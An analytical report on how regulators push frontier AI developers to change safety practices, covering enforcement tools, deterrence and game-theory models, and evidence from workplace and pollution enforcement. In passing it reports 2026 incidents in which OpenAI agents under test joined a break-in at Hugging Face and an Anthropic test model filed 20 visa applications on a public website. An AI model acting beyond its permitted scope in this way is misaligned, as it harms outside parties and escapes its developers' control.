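# How Regulators Get Frontier AI Developers to Change Their Safety Practices: Cooperation, Sanctions and Formal Governance Roles

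## What tools does a regulator have, and what counts as a safety change?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Governments in Europe, Britain and the United States want these companies to test their models harder, safeguard them better and report problems sooner. They have four kinds of tool: asking for changes, using legal powers to inspect a company and give it orders, imposing sanctions, and creating a formal seat or check in the company's decision-making. It is harder to establish whether any of these tools changes what a developer does.

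### The developers and their decisions

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten frontier AI developers in the United States, which spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce a frontier system. The usual definition of a frontier model comes from *Frontier AI Regulation*, where Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define it as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" to let rules apply before anyone had shown a model to be dangerous. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise to put in a statute.

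California legislators tried to be more precise. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that "thinks" before it answers and that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should pick out companies instead, for instance by their yearly spending on AI research, and look at what those companies do as a whole. A spending test could miss a firm that reaches the frontier on a small budget. But wherever the line is drawn, there is good reason to look at a company's activities as a whole, because much of what matters for safety can't be seen in the finished model.

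A developer's safety decisions include how to train a model, how tightly to contain it during training and testing, and whether staff may use it before anyone outside the company can. The developer also decides when and to whom to release the model, and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Once the weights are published, nobody can reliably recall the model. The developer picks safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or watching for misuse by customers, and decides how well to protect its weights and research secrets from thieves and insiders. It also decides whom to tell when something goes wrong, and how fast.

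The incidents of 2026 drew attention to containment and reporting. In the best-known case, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long chains of steps without a person prompting each one) took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI was testing the agents at the time, so a rule that applies only from release would not have covered the incident. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

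### Four tools

Voluntary cooperation is conduct that a developer agrees to without a legal duty and can end when it chooses. The American arrangement for early government access to models is voluntary in this sense. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the government runs classified tests of a model's hacking ability and asks participating developers to hand over any model above a secret threshold for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders had little way to check whether developers were following it.

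A statutory power is a power given by law to demand information, inspect or evaluate a model, or order a measure. For example, a fire inspector has a statutory power if they may enter a hotel uninvited and tell the manager to clear a blocked exit. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, has had statutory powers since 2 August 2026.

A sanction is a penalty that a public authority imposes for conduct it objects to, such as a fine for speeding. A developer may also be excluded from government contracts or face a market restriction, which is an order that limits or ends the supply of a model to some or all customers, as with the American export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Powers and sanctions sometimes overlap. For example, an order to take a model off the market requires legal authority and also penalizes the developer.

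A formal governance role is a defined seat, observer place, veto, audit mandate or right to notice in a body that makes or oversees decisions. An outsider can hold such a role inside a developer, or a developer can hold one inside a body that writes rules. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 contains two examples. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Both roles rest on a promise, so a company that ends its arrangement with the auditor breaks no law.

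Officials' wording is a poor guide to which tool they are using. On 9 October 2026 the White House Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI), announced that AI companies must report security incidents and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, noted that the statement left open what would happen to a company that failed to comply. Without a law or penalty attached, the announcement is a request for voluntary cooperation. It may still work, since the same government buys from these companies and controls exports, but the companies would then be responding to its purchasing and export powers.

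Many voluntary commitments are made through a safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the developer adds certain safeguards before release or holds the model back. This is useful because it commits the company before it faces the commercial pressure of a launch, but the same company sets the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has crossed it. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a House of Commons committee, which took evidence in 2026, found that developers apply different thresholds and judge their own systems against them. A legislature can turn such a policy into a legal duty. California's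 SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans and would have let the state's attorney general seek damages if carelessness led to catastrophe.

### Who holds which tool

Five public bodies matter most in the cases of 2023 to 2026. These were their tools as of December 2026:

| Body | Voluntary cooperation | Statutory powers | Sanctions | Formal roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (European Commission) | Code of Practice; dialogue with developers | Demand documents, evaluate models, order measures up to withdrawal | Commission fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Independent Scientific Panel can issue alerts that lead to an evaluation |
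| US Commerce Department, with its testing unit CAISI | CAISI tests models by agreement and writes guidance | CAISI: none. Department: export controls | Market restrictions through export controls | None in developers |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Tests models before release, by agreement | None | None | Adviser to ministers |
| US state attorneys general | Informal assurances from companies | Investigate and demand documents under state law | Lawsuits for civil penalties and court orders | Can negotiate an outside monitor into a settlement |
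| Federal Trade Commission | Guidance to industry | Demand documents and testimony | Lawsuits over unfair or deceptive conduct; penalties mainly for breach of a rule or earlier order | Can negotiate outside assessments into a settlement |

The entries for the AI Office are based on *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission are general law enforcers that deal with AI mostly under consumer protection law, along with some newer state AI laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026 and kept the same job.

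The two testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, test AI models but do not regulate developers. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story, draws a comparison with car safety. The American road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results, and then sets national standards that every manufacturer must meet. CAISI only does the testing, and AI developers decide whether to submit their models. By November 2026 CAISI had also stopped publishing its research. It had $10 million a year and no permanent head. Its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which worries people who want its findings free of politics, though others think it could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

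The government announced a further £120 million for UK AISI in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money does not change the institute's legal position. The Commons committee concluded that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation, and asked for a separate regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a release or suspend a service. By itself, the institute can inform people who hold power. In late November it briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks in a letter that he then asked it to publish. He pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the same risks and asked the companies to be open and to work with the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

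A developer will probably show more to a tester that cannot punish it, which is a reason to separate testing from enforcement. But a tester that depends on invitations has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer. Giving one official too much authority is also a problem. The Federation of American Scientists objects that under the executive order the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert positioned to catch a mistake. The AI Office has the opposite problem to the institutes, because it has the legal powers but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

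### Judging whether a tool worked

A safety change is an observable change in a developer's conduct meant to reduce risk, such as a new safeguard, a delayed release, tighter security or a new disclosure. Signing an accord or paying a fine does not count, even if the fine is large and the company pays promptly. Six questions help to judge a regulator's use of a tool.

1. What did the authority demand? Some demands are too loose for anyone to fail them. Burnham's request that companies be "transparent and responsible" is of this kind. Compare the ten voluntary practices that CAISI and two security agencies issued for incidents in training and testing. One of them, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports, is to confirm containment before agents resume work. An outsider with access could check that.

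2. What changed? The answer has to be something the developer now does differently. Christoph warns of the alternative, paperwork that satisfies the legal requirement and tells nobody anything useful about safety.

3. How soon did it change? Developers replace their models within months, so a safeguard can arrive after the model that needed it has gone out of use. Dates also matter for working out causes.

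4. Did it last? Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluators, yet they can limit the evaluators' access or drop them altogether. A practice that survives a change of leadership or a close race with a competitor is worth more than one that has only seen good weather.

5. Did it reduce risk? This is the hardest to answer, because the worst outcomes are rare and a quiet year proves little. A safeguard can also exist and do nothing. Scale AI, a data and testing company, worked with CAISI on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and ran about 30 frontier models on it. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Anyone who had counted the recognition as protection would have been wrong.

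6. Would it have happened anyway? Developers have reasons of their own to improve safety, among them customers, lawsuits and embarrassment. With five to ten firms there is no large sample to compare, so the evidence is mostly circumstantial: what the company had planned before the demand, what its competitors did without one, and the order of events.

The October reporting demand shows how much the last question can reduce a regulator's apparent success. Officials demanded immediate disclosure to the affected bodies and to the public, and Anthropic published a report on several incidents that same evening. But the demand cannot have caused the disclosure to government, which came first. Anthropic had found the incidents in late September. On the Thursday it told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the public website, and on the Friday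 it went to the task force, which had not yet issued its statement. The demand may have prompted the public report, since officials had told the company that they expected one, but Anthropic could already have had a draft ready. The activity itself had stopped before anyone in government heard of it, so the demand cannot have stopped it.

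## Why would a developer comply?

Developers sometimes improve safety without being asked, but regulators can't rely on this. Enforcement researchers therefore start with a company that would rather not comply and ask what would make it do so. The simplest answer is a penalty that makes breaking the rule more expensive than following it.

### When breaking a rule pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. In this essay, which first appeared in 1968, a person commits an offence if it promises more than they could get by spending the same time and money on something else. Offenders keep the gain either way and pay the penalty only if the authorities convict them. So for someone who cares only about the average outcome, breaking a rule pays when

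gain > p × penalty

where p is the chance of punishment. For example, a gain of €10 million is worth a €30 million penalty if the chance of having to pay is one in four.

Catching offenders takes police and courts, while raising a fine costs the state almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government saves money by catching very few of them and imposing enormous fines. A regulator can't do this if the law caps its fines. Once fines reach the cap, it can deter more offenders only by catching more, which takes staff and access to companies.

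The European Commission's fines have such a ceiling, at 3% of a developer's yearly worldwide turnover. Three per cent of 365 days is 10.95 days, so the largest possible fine equals about 11 days of revenue for any firm with a turnover above €500 million. (Below that, the alternative maximum of €15 million is higher.) Suppose a safety test would delay a release by d days, and that the firm would lose a share s of its revenue during the delay. By skipping the test it gains s × d days of revenue. On average it pays p × 10.95 days in fines. The fine therefore deters only when

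s × d < 10.95 × p

If the chance of a fine is one half and each day of delay costs a firm 30% of its daily revenue, the fine deters the firm from avoiding delays of up to about 18 days. A developer that earns €100 million a day would lose €900 million in sales from a 30-day test. Its expected fine for skipping the test is about €550 million, so skipping it saves about €350 million. If the chance of a fine is one in ten, the fine is a deterrent only for delays of less than four days.

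Nobody has measured p or s for a frontier developer, so these figures only illustrate the size of the problem. They also favour the regulator, because they assume the maximum fine. A fine based on last year's turnover is a smaller burden for a company that is growing fast. If revenue has tripled since then, a fine of 3% of last year's turnover equals less than four days of current revenue.

But this calculation leaves out a lot. A regulator may be able to fine a company again if it carries on, or order it to stop. Becker converted prison terms into money by adding up lost earnings and the value a prisoner puts on freedom, and the same can be done roughly for orders. An order that removes half of a firm's revenue for 60 days costs it 30 days of revenue, nearly three times the maximum fine. Personal liability also changes the calculation, because an executive who decides to skip a test doesn't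 pay the company's fine but would pay their own.

Reputation is harder to value in money. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe interviews with executives of large companies that had been through public scandals. The scandals seldom did serious damage to profits, but the executives cared deeply about their own reputations and their companies' as ends in themselves.

These omissions may help explain why the simple model predicts too much lawbreaking. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) point out that many firms comply even where audits are rare and penalties low, and *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a review by Alm and Shimshack (2014), concludes that deterrence alone cannot account for how firms behave. One possible explanation is that a company expects to deal with the same regulator again and expects its record to affect how it is treated.

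### A regulator that remembers

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modelled this longer relationship as a game. He had looked into two pollution cases in California. In one district, a company and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gas) would have, and for less money. In another, a company fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could.

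Both sides did better in the first district, but each had to take a risk. The company developed its method without formal approval, and the agency went along without knowing whether the company's estimates were accurate. The company sent formal letters about its progress, which the agency would discuss only by phone.

The game reduces this to two choices for each side. The company complies or evades, and the regulator is flexible or strict. Scholz gave the company costs of $1 million to $4 million a year. The usual textbook numbers for this kind of game, the prisoner's dilemma, are easier to work with and keep the same order. The company's payoffs are then:

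| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3 | 0 |
| Company evades | 5 | 1 |

If the company and the regulator meet only once, the company does better by evading. Its payoff is 5 instead of 3 if the regulator is flexible, and 1 instead of 0 if the regulator is strict. In Scholz's pollution example, the regulator likewise does better by being strict, whatever the company does. They end up in a legal battle that gives the company 1, although both would prefer to cooperate, which would give the company 3.

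Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat. It is flexible in the first round, then strict after any round in which the company evades and flexible after any round in which it complies. The company now has to weigh what it gains by evading today against stricter treatment in the next round. The weight it gives to future payoffs depends on its discount factor, w, which runs from 0 to 1. A payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 3w today, and in the round after that 3w².

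A company that always complies gets

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

A company that always evades gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Multiplying both totals by (1 − w) shows that complying is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, or when w is at least 1/2.

There is a cleverer way to cheat. The company evades, complies for one round while the regulator punishes it, and then evades again once the regulator has forgiven it. Its payoffs alternate between 5 and 0:

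5 + 0 + 5w² + 0 + … = 5 / (1 − w²)

Complying does at least as well when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proved that if neither of these two strategies beats steady compliance against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does, so the company needs a discount factor of at least 2/3. Scholz extended the proof to a company that has already evaded and is reconsidering, and with these payoffs the threshold is the same.

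Scholz calculated a company's w by multiplying its discount factor for future money by its estimate of the chance that there will be another round. He put the discount factor at about 0.8 a year for an average industrial firm, using the cost of capital at the time. That is above the 2/3 threshold if the company is sure the regulator will still be there. But 0.8 × 5/6 is 2/3, so if the company sees more than a one in six chance that a new government will abolish the regulator before next year's round, compliance stops paying, even while the regulator still exists.

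Slow detection does similar damage. If the regulator takes two years instead of one to find out what the company did, each round lasts two years and w falls from 0.8 to 0.64, which is slightly too low.

A race between developers can also weaken the incentive to comply. Scholz observed that firms close to bankruptcy care little about later rounds. A developer that expects to gain a decisive lead over its competitors may care just as little, because it expects to have won by then. The race also increases the immediate gain from evasion. If the payoff for evading a flexible regulator rises from 5 to 6, the threshold reaches 1, and no company that discounts the future at all will comply. This extends Scholz's model to a case he didn't consider, and how far it applies depends on what a developer's leaders believe about the race.

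The regulator can also move the threshold. In another of Scholz's examples, a hypothetical one about workplace safety, it starts at 0.67. Letting cooperative firms choose methods that are 10% cheaper lowers it to 0.23. Lighter penalties for firms with a good record have about the same effect, and Scholz found that how much lighter they are matters more than the overall level of the penalties. But adding $150 to a cooperative firm's costs of $9,400 raises the threshold to 0.92, so firms may stop cooperating if the regulator keeps raising its demands on them.

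### Persuasion with a threat behind it

The companies in Scholz's game care only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite give much the same advice without assuming this. Braithwaite spent years interviewing managers and watching inspections in industries such as pharmaceuticals, coal mining and nursing homes. He found that nursing home managers often agreed to costly improvements even where the authorities never took anyone to court. Some said they did it because it was the law, others because the inspector had convinced them that it was best for the residents. But managers could also be hard-headed about profit, and sometimes the same manager showed both attitudes within a month.

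Companies driven by profit will take advantage of a regulator who relies on persuasion alone. But relying on punishment insults people who were trying to do the right thing, and they respond by doing only what the law strictly requires. Punishment also takes up a regulator's resources, and Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a highly punitive mine inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines.

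Responsive regulation is an approach based on an enforcement pyramid. Regulators start at the wide base with persuasion, move up to harsher measures only if the company doesn't respond, and come back down when it does. They should need each higher step less often. For a frontier AI developer, the steps might be a meeting, a written warning, a formal demand for documents, a fine, and finally an order that takes the model off the market. A second pyramid covers the style of regulation, from letting an industry regulate itself at the base to detailed government commands at the top.

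The severe sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid matter even if regulators never use them. Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey too, but only if they believed that the government would punish the 5%. On this view, a severe sanction mostly influences companies that will never face it, by assuring them that they won't be the only ones paying to comply. Bowles based his percentages on experience, and they may not apply to an industry of five to ten companies, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

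Some companies don't respond to financial penalties at all. Inspectors told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented instructions so much that they let the government put them out of business. To deal with such owners, a regulator needs the power to revoke a licence or otherwise stop the activity. In AI, the equivalent is an order to withdraw a model or halt a training run. The UK AI Security Institute can only persuade developers, and has to hope that they fear what ministers or Parliament might do.

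### Objections to the pyramid

A pyramid needs penalties between its mildest and most severe steps. Suppose a regulator can only write letters or ban a product. The company knows the regulator won't ban a major product over a late report, so it can safely ignore letters about late reports. The American federal government is close to this position with frontier AI, since it has little between voluntary testing and export controls. A legislature can add the missing steps, such as modest fines or compulsory audits. Until it does, officials can sometimes narrow a severe measure, for instance by restricting one dangerous feature instead of the whole model. That helps, but even a narrower ban is a blunt response to a missing document.

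Another objection is that tit-for-tat lets a company evade once before the regulator punishes it. Scholz counts it as a strength that the regulator loses only once to a company that always evades. A regulator can tolerate one loss if the company has hidden some paperwork, but not if a developer has published the weights of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because no later punishment gets the weights back.

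Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails against a profit-seeking offender whom the regulator will meet only once, such as a foreigner who cheats customs. They add that the state has the resources to punish automatically only for the most serious offences. In principle, a regulator should start near the top of the enforcement pyramid for the few decisions that nobody can reverse, by requiring the developer to show that its safeguards work before it acts, and use persuasion for everything else. But this only works if someone can tell in advance which decisions are irreversible and dangerous, and even the developers often can't.

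Companies may also take leniency for weakness. Scholz cites interviews in which many American workplace safety inspectors recalled at least one company that had used their trust to cheat. Under tit-for-tat, though, the regulator punishes the first evasion it detects, and the strategy is simple enough for companies to recognise. A harsher regulator could permanently blacklist a company that cheats, but the company would then have no reason to reform.

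A new regulator has a particular difficulty because no company has seen it punish anyone. Scholz expected new agencies to be mostly strict at first, until hostile firms learned that cooperation served them better. He also showed that an agency can become permanently lenient if it values the industry's political support more than the results it gives up. It will then be flexible whatever companies do, and they will evade every time. He compared this to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to regulate.

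*Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement* (Gezelius, 2019) raises a different doubt, about whether firms accept the rules as fair. It suggests that the strategy works only if the regulator can bring the law and people's moral views into line. This hypothesis is plausible, since a company that thinks a rule is pointless may see the first penalty as an attack and fight back. Regulators of frontier AI have a starting point, because the developers have published safety frameworks in which they already accept many of the regulators' aims.

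### The regulator knows less than the company

All of this assumes that the regulator eventually finds out what the company did, which is a large assumption in frontier AI. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, start from the premise that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Ball and Ramakrishnan also write that the government lacks technical expertise. They argue that reducing uncertainty about the risks may be the most important job of frontier AI regulation for now.

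A regulator's ignorance weakens each of the tools described so far. It lowers p, so fines deter less. It lengthens the rounds of Scholz's game, so the future counts for less. It also makes the right step on the pyramid harder to choose, because the regulator can't distinguish a company that tried and failed from one that never tried.

The small number of frontier AI developers makes cooperation somewhat easier. Scholz links cooperation to frequent contact, and cites figures from the early 1980s. The federal workplace safety agency, which had a reputation for strictness, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's dairy inspectorate, which was known as more cooperative, had one for every 63. An AI regulator has only a handful of companies to watch, so even the AI Office's 36 evaluators could get to know each of them well if the companies let them see enough.

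Such a regulator could write rules that prescribe a method, such as a test every developer must run, or a result, such as a maximum level of harm. To prescribe a method, it has to know which test is best, and the answer may change within months. Prescribing a result works for smoke from a chimney, which an inspector can measure, but works badly for a catastrophe that has never happened, because a developer with poor safeguards and one with excellent safeguards may have identical records until something goes wrong.

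Management-based regulation, a term associated with the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, avoids both problems by making the company do the planning. The law requires the company to identify its hazards, write down how it will control them, follow that plan and keep records that an inspector can check. Many food producers already have to find the points where contamination could get in and monitor each one, and the inspector examines this system as well as the food. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models is similar in that it would also cover procedures, such as how a company watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems.

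Ayres and Braithwaite's version, enforced self-regulation, gives the state a larger role. Each firm writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and the authority enforces them if the firm doesn't. This would stop a developer from quietly relaxing a threshold in its safety framework the week before a launch, because the change would need approval and the old threshold would still be binding.

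This approach uses the company's knowledge without relying entirely on its good will, but someone outside the company still has to judge whether the plan is good. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, which sounds reasonable. They recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision, building the regulator's expertise quickly, and moving towards more specific rules over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The main weakness of any company-written plan is that it may omit a risk, which an inspector could miss even after checking every promise in the plan.

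### Complying alone

A developer also has to think about its competitors. If it holds back a model for a month of testing and the others don't, some of its customers will leave, and some may not come back. Its leaders may want to run the test and still decide that they would lose too much business if no other developer ran it. If every developer has to run the same test, customers have nowhere better to go, and each company loses much less by waiting.

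Under the deterrence condition, a fine with a one in two chance of being imposed was enough to enforce delays of up to 18 days when delay cost 30% of revenue. If all competitors are waiting too and delay costs only 5% of revenue, the same fine with the same chance of being imposed can enforce delays of up to about 109 days. The 5% is invented, but any reduction in the cost of delay lets the fine enforce longer delays. This lower cost also explains how a company can refuse to do something on its own and then support a law that would make everyone do it.

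This works only if the rule applies equally in practice. A developer that expects a competitor to evade the rule, or to escape it by operating in another country, is in the same position as it would be without the rule. As with Bowles's 75%, companies that are willing to comply need to see the regulator act against those that aren't. Identical requirements may also be unfair, because a large developer can afford a compliance department more easily than a small one. A large developer might therefore support a rule partly because it would burden newcomers.

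Because there are so few companies, they can also act together against the regulator more easily. Scholz considers firms that jointly offer to cooperate at a lower standard than the agency wanted. The agency will be tempted to accept if the alternative is to fight all of them at once. He thinks this is most likely when the firms are well organised and the agency is isolated and regulates only one industry. An AI regulator that supervises five or ten developers, and depends on them for most of its information, could easily end up in that position.

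## What do inspections, fines and pledges achieve in other hazardous industries?

The best evidence on enforcement comes from studies of factories, paper mills and nursing homes, where there are enough sites for researchers to compare those a regulator visited or fined with those it left alone. Most of these studies are American, and most deal with harms that are easy to count, such as workplace injuries and water pollution.

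### Inspections

Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have had accidents, which makes it hard to tell whether inspections reduce injuries. In California, however, inspectors picked some workplaces in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.5% after an inspection and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspections hurt a firm's sales, employment or chances of survival.

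The study is a little less random than its title suggests. According to a Department of Labor review published under the same title, the researchers didn't have the list from which inspectors had drawn their sample, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and a few other features. Because inspectors had some discretion, some of those firms may have been selected but not inspected. The department rates the evidence as moderate.

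The same three researchers later studied a real lottery, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, used between 2001 and 2010 to decide which workplaces to inspect among those with injury rates two to four times the national average. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces. Those selected had 3% fewer serious injuries (ones that kept somebody off work) than those not selected, over the year of the inspection and the next three. OSHA visited only about 80% of the selected workplaces, and for these the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. An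 inspection cost about $3,400.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate for OSHA's random inspections: each prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, or 9%. The longer period may explain part of the difference. The comparison group may also explain part of it, because OSHA later inspected 24% of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery, and the smaller estimate isn't adjusted for that. Together, the studies suggest that a random visit to a dangerous workplace probably prevents between 4% and 10% of its serious injuries. That is good value at $3,400 a visit, but most of the injuries still happen. The 2023 paper also calculates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most.

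### Do inspections need penalties?

Older research suggests that inspections reduce injuries mainly when they lead to a penalty. Gray and Scholz (1993), in *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work*, followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty. According to the working-paper version, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries*, inspections without penalties appeared to have no effect. The inspections were not random, so the researchers had to correct statistically for factors such as inspectors visiting plants after a bad year. They estimated that all of OSHA's enforcement had reduced injuries in the sample by only about 2%, presumably because few plants received a penalty in any one year.

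The size of the penalty seems to have mattered much less. In *Analyzing the Equity and Efficiency of OSHA Enforcement*, Gray and Scholz (1991) found that small penalties reduced injuries as much as large ones did, and took less of the inspectors' time. This fits poorly with Becker's model, in which doubling a fine deters as much as doubling the chance of having to pay it. One explanation is that managers can't attend to everything, so they concentrate on whatever looks most urgent. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe how an inspection that finds serious problems may surprise management. On this account, the penalty works by drawing managers' attention to safety, and even a small one can do that.

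The effect also faded. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) applied the same model to later years and found that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. The decline appeared in nearly every kind of plant, and the paper couldn't fully explain it. But the decline doesn't seem to hold everywhere. The Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, reviewed studies from 1990 to 2013 and reported strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. The randomised studies can't isolate the effect of penalties, because only the inspections were assigned by lottery.

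### Fines and the plants next door

All these studies measure what happened at the inspected plant, but deterrence theories are mostly about the effect on other plants. The best study of that effect is *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005), which examined 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Each mill had to report every month how much of two common pollutants it had released into the water, and its permit set a limit for each.

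The mills exceeded their pollution limits 423 times in nine years, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. Only eight of the 23 regulators fined anyone for these pollutants. Yet in the year after a fine, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds, and the other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined.

Shimshack and Ward explain this by how mill managers judge the chance of punishment. Becker's formula treats that chance as a known number, but managers have to guess it, and their best evidence is how the regulator has recently treated other mills. One fine therefore raises the expected cost of a violation at every mill in the state. The effect fades, and by the second year the reduction had shrunk to about 27%, so a regulator has to keep renewing its reputation.

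Non-monetary measures had much less effect than fines. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from the regulators' 44 formal orders, notices and similar actions, either on the mill concerned or on its neighbours. An extra inspection helped, but far less than an extra fine. In a follow-up paper, they found that enforcement can also lead plants to go further beyond what the law requires, so a mill already well within its pollution limit might cut its pollution again.

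There are two reasons for caution. First, regulators chose when to fine, and a regulator that has just become stricter may also be doing other things that reduce pollution. The study uses statistical controls for many such differences, but 24 fines is a small sample. Second, the pollution figures came from the mills themselves. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was on site, which would have suggested that they were hiding some of it the rest of the time, and found no sign of this. Mill employees also had good reason to report honestly, since they risked prison for falsifying a report, while the company risked a fine for exceeding its limit.

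### Publicity

In January 2009 OSHA inspected a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. That April it imposed penalties of $73,275 and issued a press release suggesting that the plant wasn't committed to protecting its workers. The local newspaper ran the story the same day. A month later the agency told its regional offices to issue press releases whenever penalties reached $40,000 (or $45,000 in some regions), but it didn't announce this rule to the public.

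The cutoff created a natural experiment, because a plant with a penalty of $39,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $41,000, but the second was far more likely to appear in the newspaper. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others. A 2017 draft of the paper reports that when a plant's penalty was just above the cutoff, inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. Because officials applied the rule loosely, a penalty just above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. The effect of a press release was therefore 0.45 divided by 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations. Comparable workplaces with no press release about a nearby plant averaged 2.36 violations, so the reduction was 73%.

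The effect weakened with distance, to about 36% within 10 kilometres and around 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). The draft shows no effect on workplaces in other sectors, even nearby ones. It also reports that, at workplaces near a plant just above the cutoff, OSHA opened 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Such accidents are rare, however, and the estimate is only just statistically significant at the 5% level.

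Johnson concludes that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In an earlier draft, Johnson estimated 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres, and described this as probably a large underestimate. The number depends on how far the press release's effect spreads. A press release costs an agency very little, and OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces in a year.

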